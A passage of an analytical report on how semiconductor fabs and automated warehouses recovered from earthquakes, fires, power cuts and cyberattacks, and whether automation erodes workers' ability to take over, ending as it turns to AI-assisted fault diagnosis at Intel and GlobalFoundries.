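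The Kaga earthquake struck on New Year's Day, and Toshiba struggled to find duct workers during the holiday and lacked scaffolding and lighting. The skill needed to mend a duct above a cleanroom ceiling has little to do with how automated the fab is. A long recovery is therefore poor evidence that fab staff have forgotten how to run their tools.

Missing records caused some of the delay at Oita. Toshiba's other plants sent many spare parts, but staff then spent a long time checking detailed specifications and part numbers. The company later built a shared database and stocked more spares. In 2024 it found replacements much faster, with help from equipment makers and other companies.

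### TSMC's rehearsed recoveries

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck on 3 April 2024. TSMC recovered more than 70% of its tools within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to a company statement reported by the market research firm TrendForce. In a filing summarised by Moomoo, a share-trading platform, TSMC made a more limited claim that excluded certain production lines in the worst affected areas.

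The share of tools back in service can greatly overstate how much a fab can produce, because each lot of wafers needs every type of tool on its route. Suppose a fully loaded fab has ten types of tool and ten tools of each type. If seven of the ten lithography tools, which print the circuit patterns, are still out, 93% of all tools are working, but the fab can produce only 30% of its usual output. Industry insiders cited in Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) say lithography tools are also among the slowest to return, because their makers have to help recalibrate them.

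Even so, three days is fast. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake in 1999 shut TSMC for nearly two weeks, according to *TSMC Demonstrates Exceptional Resilience Following Earthquake*, which cites an EE Times article. TSMC then spent years strengthening its fabs. According to its *Earthquake Continuity Plans Surpassing Legal Requirements*, the company began using new equipment anchors in 2000, dampers that cut shaking by 15–20% in new buildings in 2008, and platforms that isolate furnaces from the floor in 2013. After another earthquake in 2016, it fitted stoppers to keep its tall stockers from sliding.

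TSMC also trained 180 "earthquake protection guards" and wrote recovery procedures that apply across its fabs. Engineering and facilities departments hold emergency drills every quarter, and each fab director runs a business continuity drill at least every two years. According to its annual report, the company had completed 608 full-scale exercises by 2024, along with 126 tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario. On-site contractors have to take part. TSMC tightened its procedures using a scenario in which a magnitude 6 earthquake coincides with a complete loss of power.

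TSMC held 116 evacuation drills and 66 fire drills in 2024. These drills prepare staff for emergencies more than for restarting tools, which involves tasks such as realigning scanners. The business continuity drills are closer to that work, but TSMC does not report how staff performed in them.

Other Taiwanese chipmakers recovered at a similar pace in April 2024, which suggests that TSMC's drills only partly explain its recovery speed. TrendForce reported that Vanguard International Semiconductor, a TSMC affiliate, had about 80% of its affected machines back by noon the next day. UMC, a rival of TSMC, moved staff into an older fab in Hsinchu to put displaced machines back in position, clean wafers and replace quartz tubes. It expected the work to take two or three days, or perhaps a week. All three companies could draw on Taiwan's many equipment engineers.

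The magnitude 6.4 earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker than the one in April 2024 but cost TSMC more. The company's losses after insurance were about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million), compared with about NT$3 billion for the earlier earthquake, according to its annual report. It had largely resumed production by 23 January, according to Taiwanese newspapers cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025). Skilled technicians can get a tool running again in hours, but they cannot save wafers that have broken inside it. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage but had to scrap some wafers.

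A magnitude 7.0 earthquake followed on 27 December 2025. According to TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025), supply-chain sources expected TSMC to be near full output within two days, while a memory fab in Taoyuan faced three to five days of clearing debris and recalibrating tools. By then, staff who had worked in Taiwan since early 2024 could have gone through three real recoveries.

### Borrowed engineers at Renesas

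Renesas faced a much harder recovery in 2011. Its Naka plant, north-east of Tokyo, made about 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small processors that control a car's engine, brakes and other systems. The earthquake of 11 March brought down walls and ceilings and damaged hundreds of precision machines. According to Matsuo, the cleanrooms were so dirty that people could walk in wearing street shoes.

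Ten days later, Renesas expected to need six months to restart mass production. The company reported at the time that it had sent a team of engineers, machinists and structural designers to assess the damage. A production expert who joined the repair recalled leaking acid pipes, dangerous high-voltage lines and an aftershock every two hours. Others thought two and a half months was optimistic, but he told Renesas's engineers, "we'll finish the initial repair in 10 days", according to The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013).

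The ten days were not enough to finish the whole job, but the pressure seems to have helped. *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery*, in Design News, reports that the equipment was back in place within 20 days. Power Systems Design reported that Renesas restarted its 200 mm line on 1 June and its 300 mm line on 6 June, about three months earlier than the company had first forecast.

At the peak, more than 2,500 people a day came to help from carmakers, electronics companies, equipment makers and construction firms. The plant normally employed only several hundred, Renesas executive Mahoney told The Detroit Bureau. Mahoney estimated that as many as 80,000 people took part, including those who prepared new equipment elsewhere. Competitors helped too, partly because a typical car contains chips from several makers. If Renesas could not deliver, carmakers would build fewer cars and need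 fewer chips from its competitors.

The plant's use of outside help does not show that its staff could no longer repair it. A few hundred people could not have rebuilt two wrecked fabs in three months, however skilled they were, and much of the work was construction. The visitors also helped manage the project by running many repairs at the same time. Matsuo's account is detailed but may be sympathetic to Renesas, since he had advised the company's predecessors until 2010 and interviewed one of its executives.

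Renesas needed its employees' knowledge most when it tried to move production. It had inherited fabs from Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, and each group had developed its own processes. Even fabs with the same wafer size and line width could need a lot of work before one could make the other's chips. Renesas chose GlobalFoundries as an outside supplier because it had taken over an old Hitachi fab, and some Renesas engineers knew that it could do the job.

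Customers also limited what engineers could change at Naka. Carmakers' suppliers certify the production line for each chip, including its equipment and recipe, so an engineer who found a quicker way to restart, such as using a different tool, could not simply use it. Matsuo cites a suggestion that certification prolonged the recovery, so the same engineers might have restarted the line sooner if they had had the authority to change it.

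Renesas expected to regain its full capacity to ship chips by the end of September, but only with the help of other fabs. Its Naka fab reached 90% of its original capacity that month, according to Design News. The company later set a target of restarting within one month of an earthquake as strong as the one in 2011.

It met that time after a smaller disaster, a fire on 19 March 2021 that damaged part of Naka's 300 mm building. Around 1,600 people a day came from partner companies, equipment makers, materials suppliers and builders, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021), and production restarted on 17 April, 29 days after the fire. Output then depended on replacement tools. Capacity was at 88% by the end of May, and the last machine had arrived only on 27 May, Renesas (2021) reported. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reports that the building returned to its previous output on 24 June. In the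 meantime, Renesas expected other plants to make 98% of the products it could outsource, according to its *UPDATE 6* (2021).

Naka's staff were already practiced at restarting the plant when the fire broke out. Five weeks earlier, an earthquake had stopped the plant, and they had restored full capacity in eight days, as Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation* reports. Another earthquake stopped the plant in March 2022, and that recovery took longer than Renesas had first announced, according to Evertiq's *Renesas delays Naka fab's return pre-earthquake production*.

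### The Kumamoto earthquake of 2026

The most recent large test was an earthquake on 28 July 2026 in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, which reached the top level of the country's intensity scale. TSMC's fab there had been in commercial operation for less than two years. Its staff evacuated, and the fab was fully back to normal by 4 August, a recovery TSMC credited to its local employees and suppliers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026). Sony began a staged restart of its image sensor plant the same day and expected to reach its earlier level by mid-August, as Evertiq's *Sony Semiconductor returns to full operations at Kumamoto facility after earthquake* (2026) reports.

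CNA's *汲取2016年地震經驗 熊本半導體業將逐步復工* (2026) reports that Japanese media attributed the quick restarts to lessons from the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes. According to Adnkronos' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations*, Mitsubishi Electric had strengthened one plant after 2016 and built another on a structure that isolates it from the ground. Both plants were partly running within two days.

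Renesas's Kawashiri factory took a month to return to its earlier production in 2016, according to Adnkronos' *Huge Kumamoto Quake Disrupts Chip Production in Kyushu* (2026). In 2026 it restarted after a week, and Renesas expected to need about three more weeks to reach full capacity, again roughly a month in total. The company's Nishiki factory in the same prefecture recovered much faster, returning to full capacity on 31 July, three days after the earthquake, according to Renesas's *UPDATE 3* (2026).

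Kawashiri is a rare case of one fab recovering from two large earthquakes ten years apart. The second recovery took about as long as the first. It should have taken longer if automation had badly eroded the staff's ability to repair the fab, and less time if the lessons of 2016 had helped greatly. But this is one factory, and the damage may have differed, so the comparison can rule out only a very large change.

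### Recovery times side by side

Two more shutdowns began without any damage to a building. In August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's network after staff made a mistake while installing a new tool that carried malicious software. TSMC (2018) reported that it had restored about 80% of the affected tools less than two days after the outbreak. All were back by 6 August, after three days, according to the TSMC annual report. The company then installed an automated system to stop people from connecting unprotected tools, according to its account of the incident.

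In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. Samsung told investors that the fab had returned to normal by the end of March, about six weeks after it stopped, and that the shutdown had affected about 71,000 wafers.

In the table, times run from the start of each shutdown, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Shutdown | First restart | Full recovery | Loss | Outside help |
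|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas Naka, 2011 earthquake | 82 days | About 200 days (forecast), including output from other fabs | – | Over 2,500 people a day at the peak |
| TSMC, 2018 virus | 80% of affected tools in under 2 days | 3 days | NT$2.6 billion ($85 million) | – |
| Yokkaichi, 2019 power cut | – | About a month (forecast) | 6 exabytes of memory for Western Digital | – |
| Samsung Austin, 2021 power cut | – | About 6 weeks | 300–400 billion won | – |
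| Renesas Naka, 2021 fire | 29 days | 97 days | – | Around 1,600 people a day at the peak |
| TSMC, April 2024 earthquake | Over 70% of tools in 10 hours | About 3 days, perhaps longer on some lines | NT$3 billion after insurance | Suppliers |
| TSMC, January 2025 earthquake | Most production in 2 days | Up to 20 days | NT$5.3 billion after insurance | – |
| TSMC Kumamoto, 2026 earthquake | – | 7 days | – | Suppliers |
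| Renesas Kawashiri, 2026 earthquake | 7 days | About 4 weeks (forecast) | "Minimal" effect on earnings | – |

"Full recovery" means different things in different rows. TSMC counts tools that are running. Renesas usually counts wafers entering the fab, which become finished chips about two months later. For the 2011 earthquake, it instead forecast its capacity to ship chips, including output from other factories. A company can make the same recovery look weeks shorter by choosing the most favourable measure.

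The different causes of the two shutdowns affect the comparison even more than the different measures of recovery. TSMC kept its power in April 2024, so its utilities and air filtration could keep running, while Samsung's fab in Austin lost power altogether. Samsung's staff in Texas also had much less experience of disasters than TSMC's, but the gap between three days and six weeks is better evidence of the effect of losing power than of a difference in skill.

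### What fast recoveries say about lost skill

TSMC's record still makes it hard to believe that automation has left fab staff generally unable to intervene. After each earthquake, TSMC's staff had to find the tools that had shifted or broken, repair them and prove that they worked, in several fabs at once. A workforce that had lost most of its repair skill could hardly have done this in a few days, even with suppliers' help.

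Newer fabs may also recover faster. Two days after the January 2025 earthquake, Fab 18, which makes some of TSMC's most advanced chips, was fully running, while the outlook for the older Fab 14 in the same part of Taiwan was still uncertain. If more advanced automation made people much worse at repairs, slower recovery at the newer fab would be more likely. However, Fab 18 has newer earthquake protection, so its technicians may have had less to repair.

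The result should not be surprising, because technicians still do preventive maintenance by hand, which keeps them in practice for much of the work in a restart. The recoveries are good evidence about maintenance skills, but much weaker evidence about work that software took over long ago, such as sequencing lots.

Frequent earthquakes also give these fabs practice that others lack. If workers stay for ten years, then by the formula for rare failures and staff turnover, 83% of them will have been through a major recovery if one happens every two years, but only 33% if one happens every 20 years. Most of the fabs in the table are in Japan and Taiwan, so their record may be a poor guide to how a fab would recover in a region with few earthquakes.

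Toshiba says it underestimated earthquake risk because its plant in Taishi, in western Japan, escaped major damage in the 1995 Kobe earthquake and quickly restored its production line. Until 2011, the company did little to prepare beyond holding evacuation drills and anchoring its equipment and shelves.

Toshiba now believes that living through a disaster gives people practical knowledge that a manual cannot. During a disaster, it gives each site wide authority and relies on experienced leaders to direct everyone else, because it considers expecting every employee to respond well unrealistic. It says its current challenge is passing on those leaders' abilities to the next generation. This is the company's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators.

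When TSMC credits its employees and suppliers together, outsiders cannot tell who diagnosed the faults. TSMC's technicians might have done nearly everything, or they might have just let in engineers from the tool makers. The ability to intervene can be strong in both cases, but in the second it would be much weaker if the suppliers could not come, for example because the same earthquake had closed the roads or because every fab in the region needed them on the same day.

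Companies could settle much of this by publishing how long their staff took to diagnose each fault, how many tools failed requalification and how many wafers they lost to mistakes after the restart. They have little reason to, because their statements are meant to reassure customers and investors, who mostly want to know when the chips will arrive.

In all these recoveries, the people who repaired the fabs restored the vehicles, controllers and dispatching software, and the published accounts do not describe anyone running a fab at volume without them. Even the 2018 virus was only a limited test of whether people could do so. It disabled tools and computers, but TSMC reported that its data were intact, so staff did not have to rebuild the record of where every lot was and which step came next.

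## How automated warehouses fail, and when people can take over

After the 2018 virus at TSMC, staff still had an accurate record of where every lot was. Morrisons lost the equivalent record for its fresh food in November 2024, and its staff had to count the stock before they could run the warehouses properly again. They could count it because they could still reach the goods, which would have been impossible in some newer warehouses.

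### Stock that only the database can find

In a traditional warehouse, every product has its own place. This wastes space, because each place has to be big enough for the most stock ever held of that product. Suppose a warehouse keeps 100 products, and its stock of each one varies evenly between nothing and ten pallets. Fixed places would need room for 1,000 pallets, but at any moment the warehouse would hold only about 500, since some products are plentiful while others are running out. If each pallet could go wherever there was room, space for 600 would nearly always be enough.

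In a system that warehouse operators call random storage, software chooses a free place for each delivery and records the location. One shelf may hold shampoo, batteries and a board game, and the same shampoo may also be in ten other places. This works well as long as the record is available.

Without a record of where items are stored, a picker has to search. Suppose the warehouse has 20,000 places and checking one takes five seconds. If an item is in only one place, the picker will check about 10,000 places on average, which takes almost 14 hours. If the item is in ten places scattered at random, the picker will find it after about 1,800 checks on average, or two and a half hours. An experienced picker is hardly any faster, because there is no pattern to learn.

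A full stocktake is a much better use of people's time. If recording the contents of one storage place takes 30 seconds, 40 people can cover all 20,000 places in a little over four hours. After that they can find everything, as long as they write down each later movement. A printed copy of the database also helps for a while. If a tenth of the stock leaves each day, the list is still mostly right the next morning, but a list of fresh food that leaves within a day or two is soon useless.

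A wrong record can stop sales even when the goods are on the shelf. The online fashion retailer ASOS lost an estimated $25 million in sales when a software fault reduced the stock that customers could order, as Rodríguez García and colleagues report in their study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Goods that nobody can reach

The British online grocer Ocado opened a grid warehouse in Andover, in southern England, in the mid-2010s. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes two grids there, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. A bin in the middle of a grid was about 40 metres from the nearest side, and no aisle led to it.

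Reaching the bins from above would not help people much. In a stack 17 bins high, an average of eight bins lie on top of the one a picker wants. If the products in a 40-item order were spread evenly through such stacks, people would have to lift out about 320 bins and find somewhere to put them.

People also could not direct the robots in place of the software, even if they knew the building well. Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes Ocado's robots passing one another at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres to spare. The control system contacts each robot ten times a second and clears it to move to a particular spot. With 600 robots, that makes 6,000 contacts a second. A technician might still be able to move a single stuck robot.

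When the automation fails in a warehouse with shelves and conveyors, people can still fill orders more slowly by walking down the aisles with a paper list, filling a trolley and pushing it to the loading bay. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Can people reach the goods without the machines? | Can they find them without the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves and conveyors, fixed places | Yes | Yes |
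| Shelves and conveyors, random storage | Yes | Only after a stocktake |
| Shelf units that robots carry to pickers | Usually, once the robots have stopped | Only after a stocktake |
| Tall racks with cranes | Lower levels at best | Depends on how the software assigns places |
| Grid storage | No | No |

When a company replaces its shelves with a grid, it loses the ability to operate manually on the day the grid opens, even though its pickers still remember how to pick. It loses much less if it keeps its shelves but adopts random storage, because a stocktake can restore the missing information about where items are.

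### What warehouse experts told the MIT researchers

Rodríguez García and colleagues spoke to more than 40 people who run, build, study or advise on automated warehouses, and reviewed 207 articles. Because companies are reluctant to discuss their weaknesses, the researchers took notes instead of recording and left out all names. They then sorted what they heard in the first 20 of their 30 interviews into themes, and listed 26 vulnerabilities in all.

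The journal version, *Managing technology-related disruptions and vulnerabilities in highly automated warehouse systems* (Rodríguez-García, Kembro and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025 and lists 48 vulnerabilities. Because the article reviews published work and the count depends on how finely the researchers divide the problems, the longer list does not mean that warehouses had become more fragile.

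Several interviewees worried about rigid automation, in which one failed part can stop the whole building. A vice president at a consumer goods company had stopped work at two warehouses in the same year, one because ice destroyed its power connection and the other because it lost its internet connection.

Many companies also depended on their equipment makers, because the new machines had little in common with the scanners and conveyors their staff knew. One consultant asked what a customer should do if a small supplier went out of business. Splitting the work among several small automated sites spreads the risk of a stoppage, but each site may then lack its own specialists and spare parts.

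The comments in the interviews that come closest to the subject of lost skill are about staff turnover. A human resources director at a retailer feared that new staff would not learn warehouse work as everything became automated, and wondered what would happen if a failure forced the company back to manual work. Another expert said that automated sites rehearse a failure only once a year because they can rarely stop for long enough. Many workers stay for only a few months and never take part.

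As a rough calculation, suppose workers stay for six months on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. About 57% of new recruits would leave before their first annual exercise. Even if everyone on the staff attended an exercise, only about 14% of the staff a year later would have been there. If the company held its exercise in spring and took on extra people for Christmas, the share would fall further in the busiest weeks. As in the earlier example of rare failures and high turnover, the workers who missed the exercise would never have had the chance to learn the skill, rather than having lost it.

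Companies in the study agreed that employees who lack expertise tend to bypass procedures to fix a problem quickly, which can damage the equipment.

All of this comes from interviews with people who know these buildings well and had little to gain from admitting weaknesses anonymously, so it is good evidence that managers see a risk to manual skills. But the researchers did not test any workers, and the human resources director was describing a fear about the future, not a failed attempt to return to manual work. The study therefore does not show how much skill anyone has lost.

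### The fire at Andover

At 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019, an electrical fault set fire to a robot charging on one of the Andover grids. The building's system for sampling the air for smoke failed to detect the fire, which spread for about half an hour before an engineer saw the flames at 2:15.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority reconstructed what happened next, partly from Ocado's security cameras. The engineers tried to put the fire out themselves and did not call the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26. Staff then turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. When they realised the fire was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called for help, about an hour after it had started.

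The robots' behaviour during the fire is less certain. The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters* reports that some firefighters said robots on the grid kept moving while crews tried to put out the fire. Rodríguez García and colleagues also write that the grid kept operating as the fire spread, but the article they cite for this dates from April 2018, ten months before the fire, so the firefighters' accounts are the better evidence. If the firefighters are right, the automated system continued its ordinary work while the building burned, and nobody on site had stopped it.

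The firefighters' main problem was reaching the fire, which was deep inside the stacks. The warehouse had no openings high up, so they had to cut holes in the roof, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Neil Odin, Hampshire's chief fire officer, said that the building was "not meant for humans to be interacting with the racking and the storage", as Retail Week reported. In an ordinary warehouse, aisles give firefighters a way in and separate the racks. The plastic bins in a dense grid can burn much more fiercely than cardboard boxes, and they leave little room for sprinkler water to run down between them.

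It was also hard to tell whether the fire was out. On the first day, Ocado believed it was contained in a corner of the grid. The next morning the company announced in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that the fire was "not contained as we believed" and that part of the roof had collapsed. Crews from seven fire services fought the fire over four days with foam, water jets and high-pressure lances, but the building was a total loss.

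The delay and the sprinklers both contributed to the fire's growth, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019). It concluded that, given those factors, the fire services could not have saved the building. An earlier call might have made a difference, but the review does not establish this. The authority was partly judging its own service and had a policy of promoting sprinklers. Even so, the camera footage and sprinkler data make its timeline more reliable than the early press reports.

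The Andover fire reduced Ocado's capacity by about 30,000 orders a week, or 10%. It cost the company about £100 million, and Ocado planned to cut 400 jobs, according to BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019). People could not pick any of the lost orders by hand at the site, so Ocado increased output at its three other centres and opened a temporary one in Andover. The rebuilt warehouse was fully operational by August 2021, two and a half years after the fire, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire*.

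The engineers' mistakes are weak evidence of deskilling. The engineers may have had poor training or unclear instructions, but nobody knows whether they would have done better before the robots arrived, and firefighting was never part of a grocery picker's job. Having people there also mattered, because a person noticed the fire when the detection system did not. If the building had been empty, the fire would have burned for longer before anyone called for help.

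### A smaller fire at Erith

In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. About 800 staff left the building before the fire service arrived, and around 100 firefighters contained the fire. It damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to a company statement in Euronews (2021).

After the Andover fire, Ocado added smoke detectors and heat sensors to its warehouses and took the plastic lids off its robots. In FPA's *Ocado Case Study*, the company's head of fire safety credits these changes with helping to contain the second fire. That is plausible, though she was describing her own employer's work. The two fires also started in different ways, so comparing them can't show how much each change helped.

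Although only 1% of the grid was damaged, Ocado shut down the automation for several days. Rodríguez García and colleagues report that it cancelled about 300,000 orders and lost an estimated £35 million in sales. Restarting the site led to about £10 million in further operating losses, and damaged stock and equipment cost roughly another £10 million. In a warehouse with aisles, staff might have closed off the burnt corner and picked from the rest, but at Erith, Ocado could not deliver the food in the undamaged part of the grid until the robots ran again.

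### Ten days at Morrisons

The attack on Blue Yonder disabled Morrisons' software but did not damage its buildings or goods. Ross Eggleton, the supermarket's logistics director, described the recovery in a post reproduced in Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm’s ransomware comeback* (2024). The company lost the warehouse management systems for fresh food, produce and bread at seven sites, which appear to have had three storage areas each. A million cases of food were on the warehouse floors, and another half a million were outside on suppliers' lorries.

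Eggleton wrote that there was no contingency plan. On the first day, staff made paper picking sheets and went "back to the 90's". On the second day, they got the sites back on schedule and divided the available stock among the shops instead of working out what each shop needed. On the third day, they counted everything in the depots.

Meanwhile, a technical team built a new copy of the warehouse software on Morrisons' own servers. The first site started using it on the fourth day. The team then copied and adjusted it for the other sites, converting one a night, and finished on the tenth day. Staff also recounted the affected products in all 500 shops, because the shops' stock records had become unreliable too.

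The stocktake shows that the missing stock record was a large part of the problem. Morrisons' chief executive told reporters that the company had been "without visibility" of its fresh stock for several days (Reuters, *UK's Morrisons says cyber attack at technology provider dented Christmas sales*, 2025). A picker can use a paper sheet to fetch 20 cases of lettuce, but someone first has to know that the lettuce is there and how old it is.

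Morrisons has not published how much it moved by hand. It warned wholesale customers that availability could drop to 60% on some products, according to Warehouse Automation's *Blue Yonder Ransomware Attack Disrupts UK Supply Chains*. That figure applies to the worst affected products, so it is not an estimate of what the warehouses handled overall. Davey reports in *UK's Morrisons says cyber attack at technology provider dented Christmas sales* that the company's sales still grew in the quarter to the end of January, but by less than the previous quarter's 4.9%. Eggleton's account is detailed, but he was in charge of the recovery and was celebrating it.

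According to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*, Sainsbury's, a larger rival that used the same supplier, had its service back while Morrisons was still on what a spokesperson called "back up systems". Going by Eggleton's description, staff improvised much of that backup after the attack. How quickly each supermarket recovered may have depended more on which software it had lost than on the skill of its staff.

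### Food by hand and fashion at a standstill

A cyberattack in April 2025 affected two parts of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) very differently. M&S sells food mainly through shops, and clothing both in shops and online. It disconnected its warehouse management systems in response to the attack. Staff then manually forecast demand, ordered goods and restocked the shops, which stayed open throughout.

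M&S's food sales still rose 7.8% over the half-year to September 2025, and the volume sold in the UK rose 2.8%, according to its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). But the profit margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. M&S attributes this largely to food it had to mark down or throw away because staff were allocating stock by hand. To keep the shelves full without good data, staff presumably sent many shops more food than the shops could sell.

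This was expensive. Food sales were roughly £4.5 billion in the half-year, so a margin 3.1 percentage points lower means about £140 million less profit, though other things contributed, including a new packaging levy. The sales figures also cover weeks when the systems were working again, so they do not show that manual allocation alone could handle the full volume. Shortly after the attack, M&S reported in *Reshaping for Growth* (2025) that poor availability was holding back food sales.

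M&S took no online orders for six weeks from 25 April, according to Logistics Matters' *M&S tallies cost of cyber attack at £131 million* (2026). Online sales of fashion, home and beauty products fell 42.9% over the half-year, while shop sales of the same products fell only 3.4%.

Online orders are much harder to fill by hand. A shop can sell whatever arrives on the lorry, but an online customer has ordered a particular shirt in a particular size. Staff have to know it is in stock, find it among thousands of similar items and send it to the right address. Staff in the clothing warehouses may have been as capable as those handling food, but their work depended far more on information they no longer had.

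The disruption continued after the systems were working again. M&S resumed home delivery in June and in-store collection in August, but shortages of some clothes and a surplus of out-of-season stock affected results into 2026, according to M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). The company spent £131.3 million on the incident in that financial year and received £100 million from its insurers.

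### Other attacks on distributors

In June 2025, a cyberattack halted the order systems of United Natural Foods (UNFI), one of the largest grocery distributors in North America, for almost ten days. Many stores of its customer Whole Foods had empty shelves. UNFI switched to manual operations at extra cost and lost at least $350 million in sales, according to *Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (Rodríguez García and Ponce, 2025).

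They do not give the volume that UNFI handled manually, but the lost sales allow a rough estimate. The company sells about $31 billion of goods a year, or around $850 million in ten days. If it lost $350 million of that, somewhat more than half of normal sales still went ahead, either by hand during the stoppage or through the restored systems soon afterwards. The share handled by hand was probably lower.

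The Japanese drinks company Asahi also had to process orders by hand after a ransomware attack in September 2025. Like the British supermarkets, it could do this because its computers had mainly taken orders and arranged deliveries, which people can do slowly with paper and a telephone.

Some distributors stopped more completely. In October 2023, attackers disabled servers that ran the warehouse management system of Ace Hardware, an American retail cooperative. Its distribution centres could not fill online orders or restock shops. Rodríguez García and colleagues write that this lasted for weeks, but the two trade reports they cite, on the attack and the recovery, are only a week apart.

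### Pickers and technicians

Robots and software have simplified some warehouse jobs, because pickers no longer have to know the layout or plan a route. The old Andover warehouse had roughly 600 robots on its main grid and about as many employees, some of whom stood below the grid bagging groceries.

Studies of automated warehouses often measure effects other than loss of skill. Rodríguez García and colleagues cite an investigation by the journalist Will Evans, who found in 2020 that Amazon's more automated warehouses tended to have higher injury rates. But a job can become more dangerous without becoming less skilled, for instance because the pace increases. They also cite research on teams of people and robots that examines "social loafing", the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. A worker who pays less attention beside a robot may still be able to do the job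 alone.

Automation has also created jobs that need more skill than picking did. Technicians have to understand motors, batteries, sensors and wireless networks, and find the fault when one small misaligned sensor stops a conveyor. Amazon runs an apprenticeship that trains some of its warehouse workers for this work. Rodríguez García and colleagues recommend using the same equipment and wiring at every site, so that a technician who knows one warehouse can make repairs at another. The engineer who spotted the Andover fire was there to look after the robots.

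The two changes affect different people and different parts of intervention. Suppose a company replaces 200 pickers who know the aisles with 100 people at robot stations and 20 technicians. The company now has more people who can diagnose a robot and far fewer who can collect an order on foot. Average skill may have risen. The company is better off in a short breakdown, because the technicians can restart the machines. But if the software is down for ten days, it has 120 people to do work that used to take 200, and most of them have never done it.

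Researchers could test whether pickers themselves lose skill by giving paper lists to people who have spent years at robot stations and comparing their speed and errors with those of people who still walk the aisles. Both groups would need to learn the building first, because otherwise the test would mostly measure who already knew it.

### Missing access, missing data and missing skill

| Failure | Duration | Reported loss | Manual method | Share of normal volume by hand | Main obstacle |
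|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocado Andover, 2019 | 2.5 years to full operation | About £100 million | None on site | None | Access, then loss of the building |
| Ocado Erith, 2021 | Several days | About £35 million in sales, plus other costs | None reported | None reported | Access |
| Morrisons, 2024 | 10 days to replace the software | Not published | Paper picking sheets and a stocktake | Not published | Data |
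| M&S food, 2025 | Not published | Roughly £140 million less profit, not all from the attack | Ordering and allocation by hand | Not published | Data |
| M&S online, 2025 | 6 weeks without orders | 42.9% of online fashion, home and beauty sales over the half-year | None | None | Data |
| UNFI, 2025 | Almost 10 days | At least $350 million in sales | Manual operations | Perhaps up to half | Data |

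The grid warehouses stopped because people could not get to the goods. At Morrisons, M&S and UNFI, people lacked information, and they could partly make up for this where the work was simple enough. Andover is the only case where poor decisions by staff clearly made things worse, and those decisions were about a fire. None of these failures is good evidence that warehouse workers had forgotten how to do their jobs.

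Lost skill could still have made the manual work slower or more wasteful. Some of the food that M&S threw away might have reached customers if staff had had more practice allocating stock by hand. The company restored its forecasting and ordering software within months, so it had little reason to find out. To separate the effects of lack of practice from those of lack of data, researchers would need records of how much people handled per hour on paper and how much they had handled before the software arrived.

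The next attack may also affect different warehouses. M&S is spending £340 million on a national food warehouse at Daventry, in the English Midlands, which will include automation and should open in 2029. It has also bought a fully automated clothing warehouse in Lichfield, which it expects to start filling orders in 2027. During the 2025 attack, staff could keep food moving with manual processes. To do so again from Daventry, they would first need to be able to reach the food inside the new building.

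## What AI assistance does to the skills needed to take over

Earlier automation in fabs alerted engineers to faults, but they still had to work out the cause. AI systems now also propose the cause, plan the repair and write the instructions for it. Companies kept people on largely for their skill in these tasks. If AI does the tasks, people may get little practice at diagnosis, even where they still approve every decision and do every repair by hand.

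### AI that diagnoses faults at Intel

Fabs need extremely pure water. Intel's limit is 0.7 parts per billion of organic carbon, and exceeding it can halt lithography. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026) describes how Intel is using AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with several steps, to manage the water and other utilities at its fabs.

When one AI agent detects an unusual pattern in the sensor data, another collects the operating documents and maintenance history. A diagnostic agent lists possible causes and requests evidence, and the system can send a robotic dog to look at the equipment. A planning agent checks parts and schedules and recommends an action, and another agent drafts the work order. A staff member reviews the diagnosis instead of making one, and can approve the plan, reject it or add information.

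Intel says its prediction models forecast trouble in the water system 90 days ahead instead of 30, with 82% fewer false alarms. It also reports 30% faster detection of anomalies, 15–20% less work for technicians and more than 120,000 hours saved a year, or about 60 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours per person. A SEMI webinar notice (2026) describes these three gains as results that Intel "is projecting", and all the figures are the company's own. Intel began integrating the agents only in 2026, so the measured gains come mainly from older prediction models.

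GlobalFoundries has used AI to diagnose defects for longer. Its Singapore fab has a system trained on millions of old wafer scans that classifies defects, traces them to a point on the production line and recommends fixes. The company's manufacturing chief, Pradip Singh, credits it with a 20% cut in scrap, according to IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries Tames AI For Real Gains* (2026). GlobalFoundries was also preparing to test a repair assistant. A technician enters the machine's model and error code, and the assistant gives the most likely cause and the fix, based on five years of error logs. Singh wants new technicians to work more like colleagues with 20 years' experience, who recognise a problem when they see it. The South Korean chipmaker SK hynix says AI has more than halved the time it spends on tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis, according to Asia Business Daily's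 *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026).

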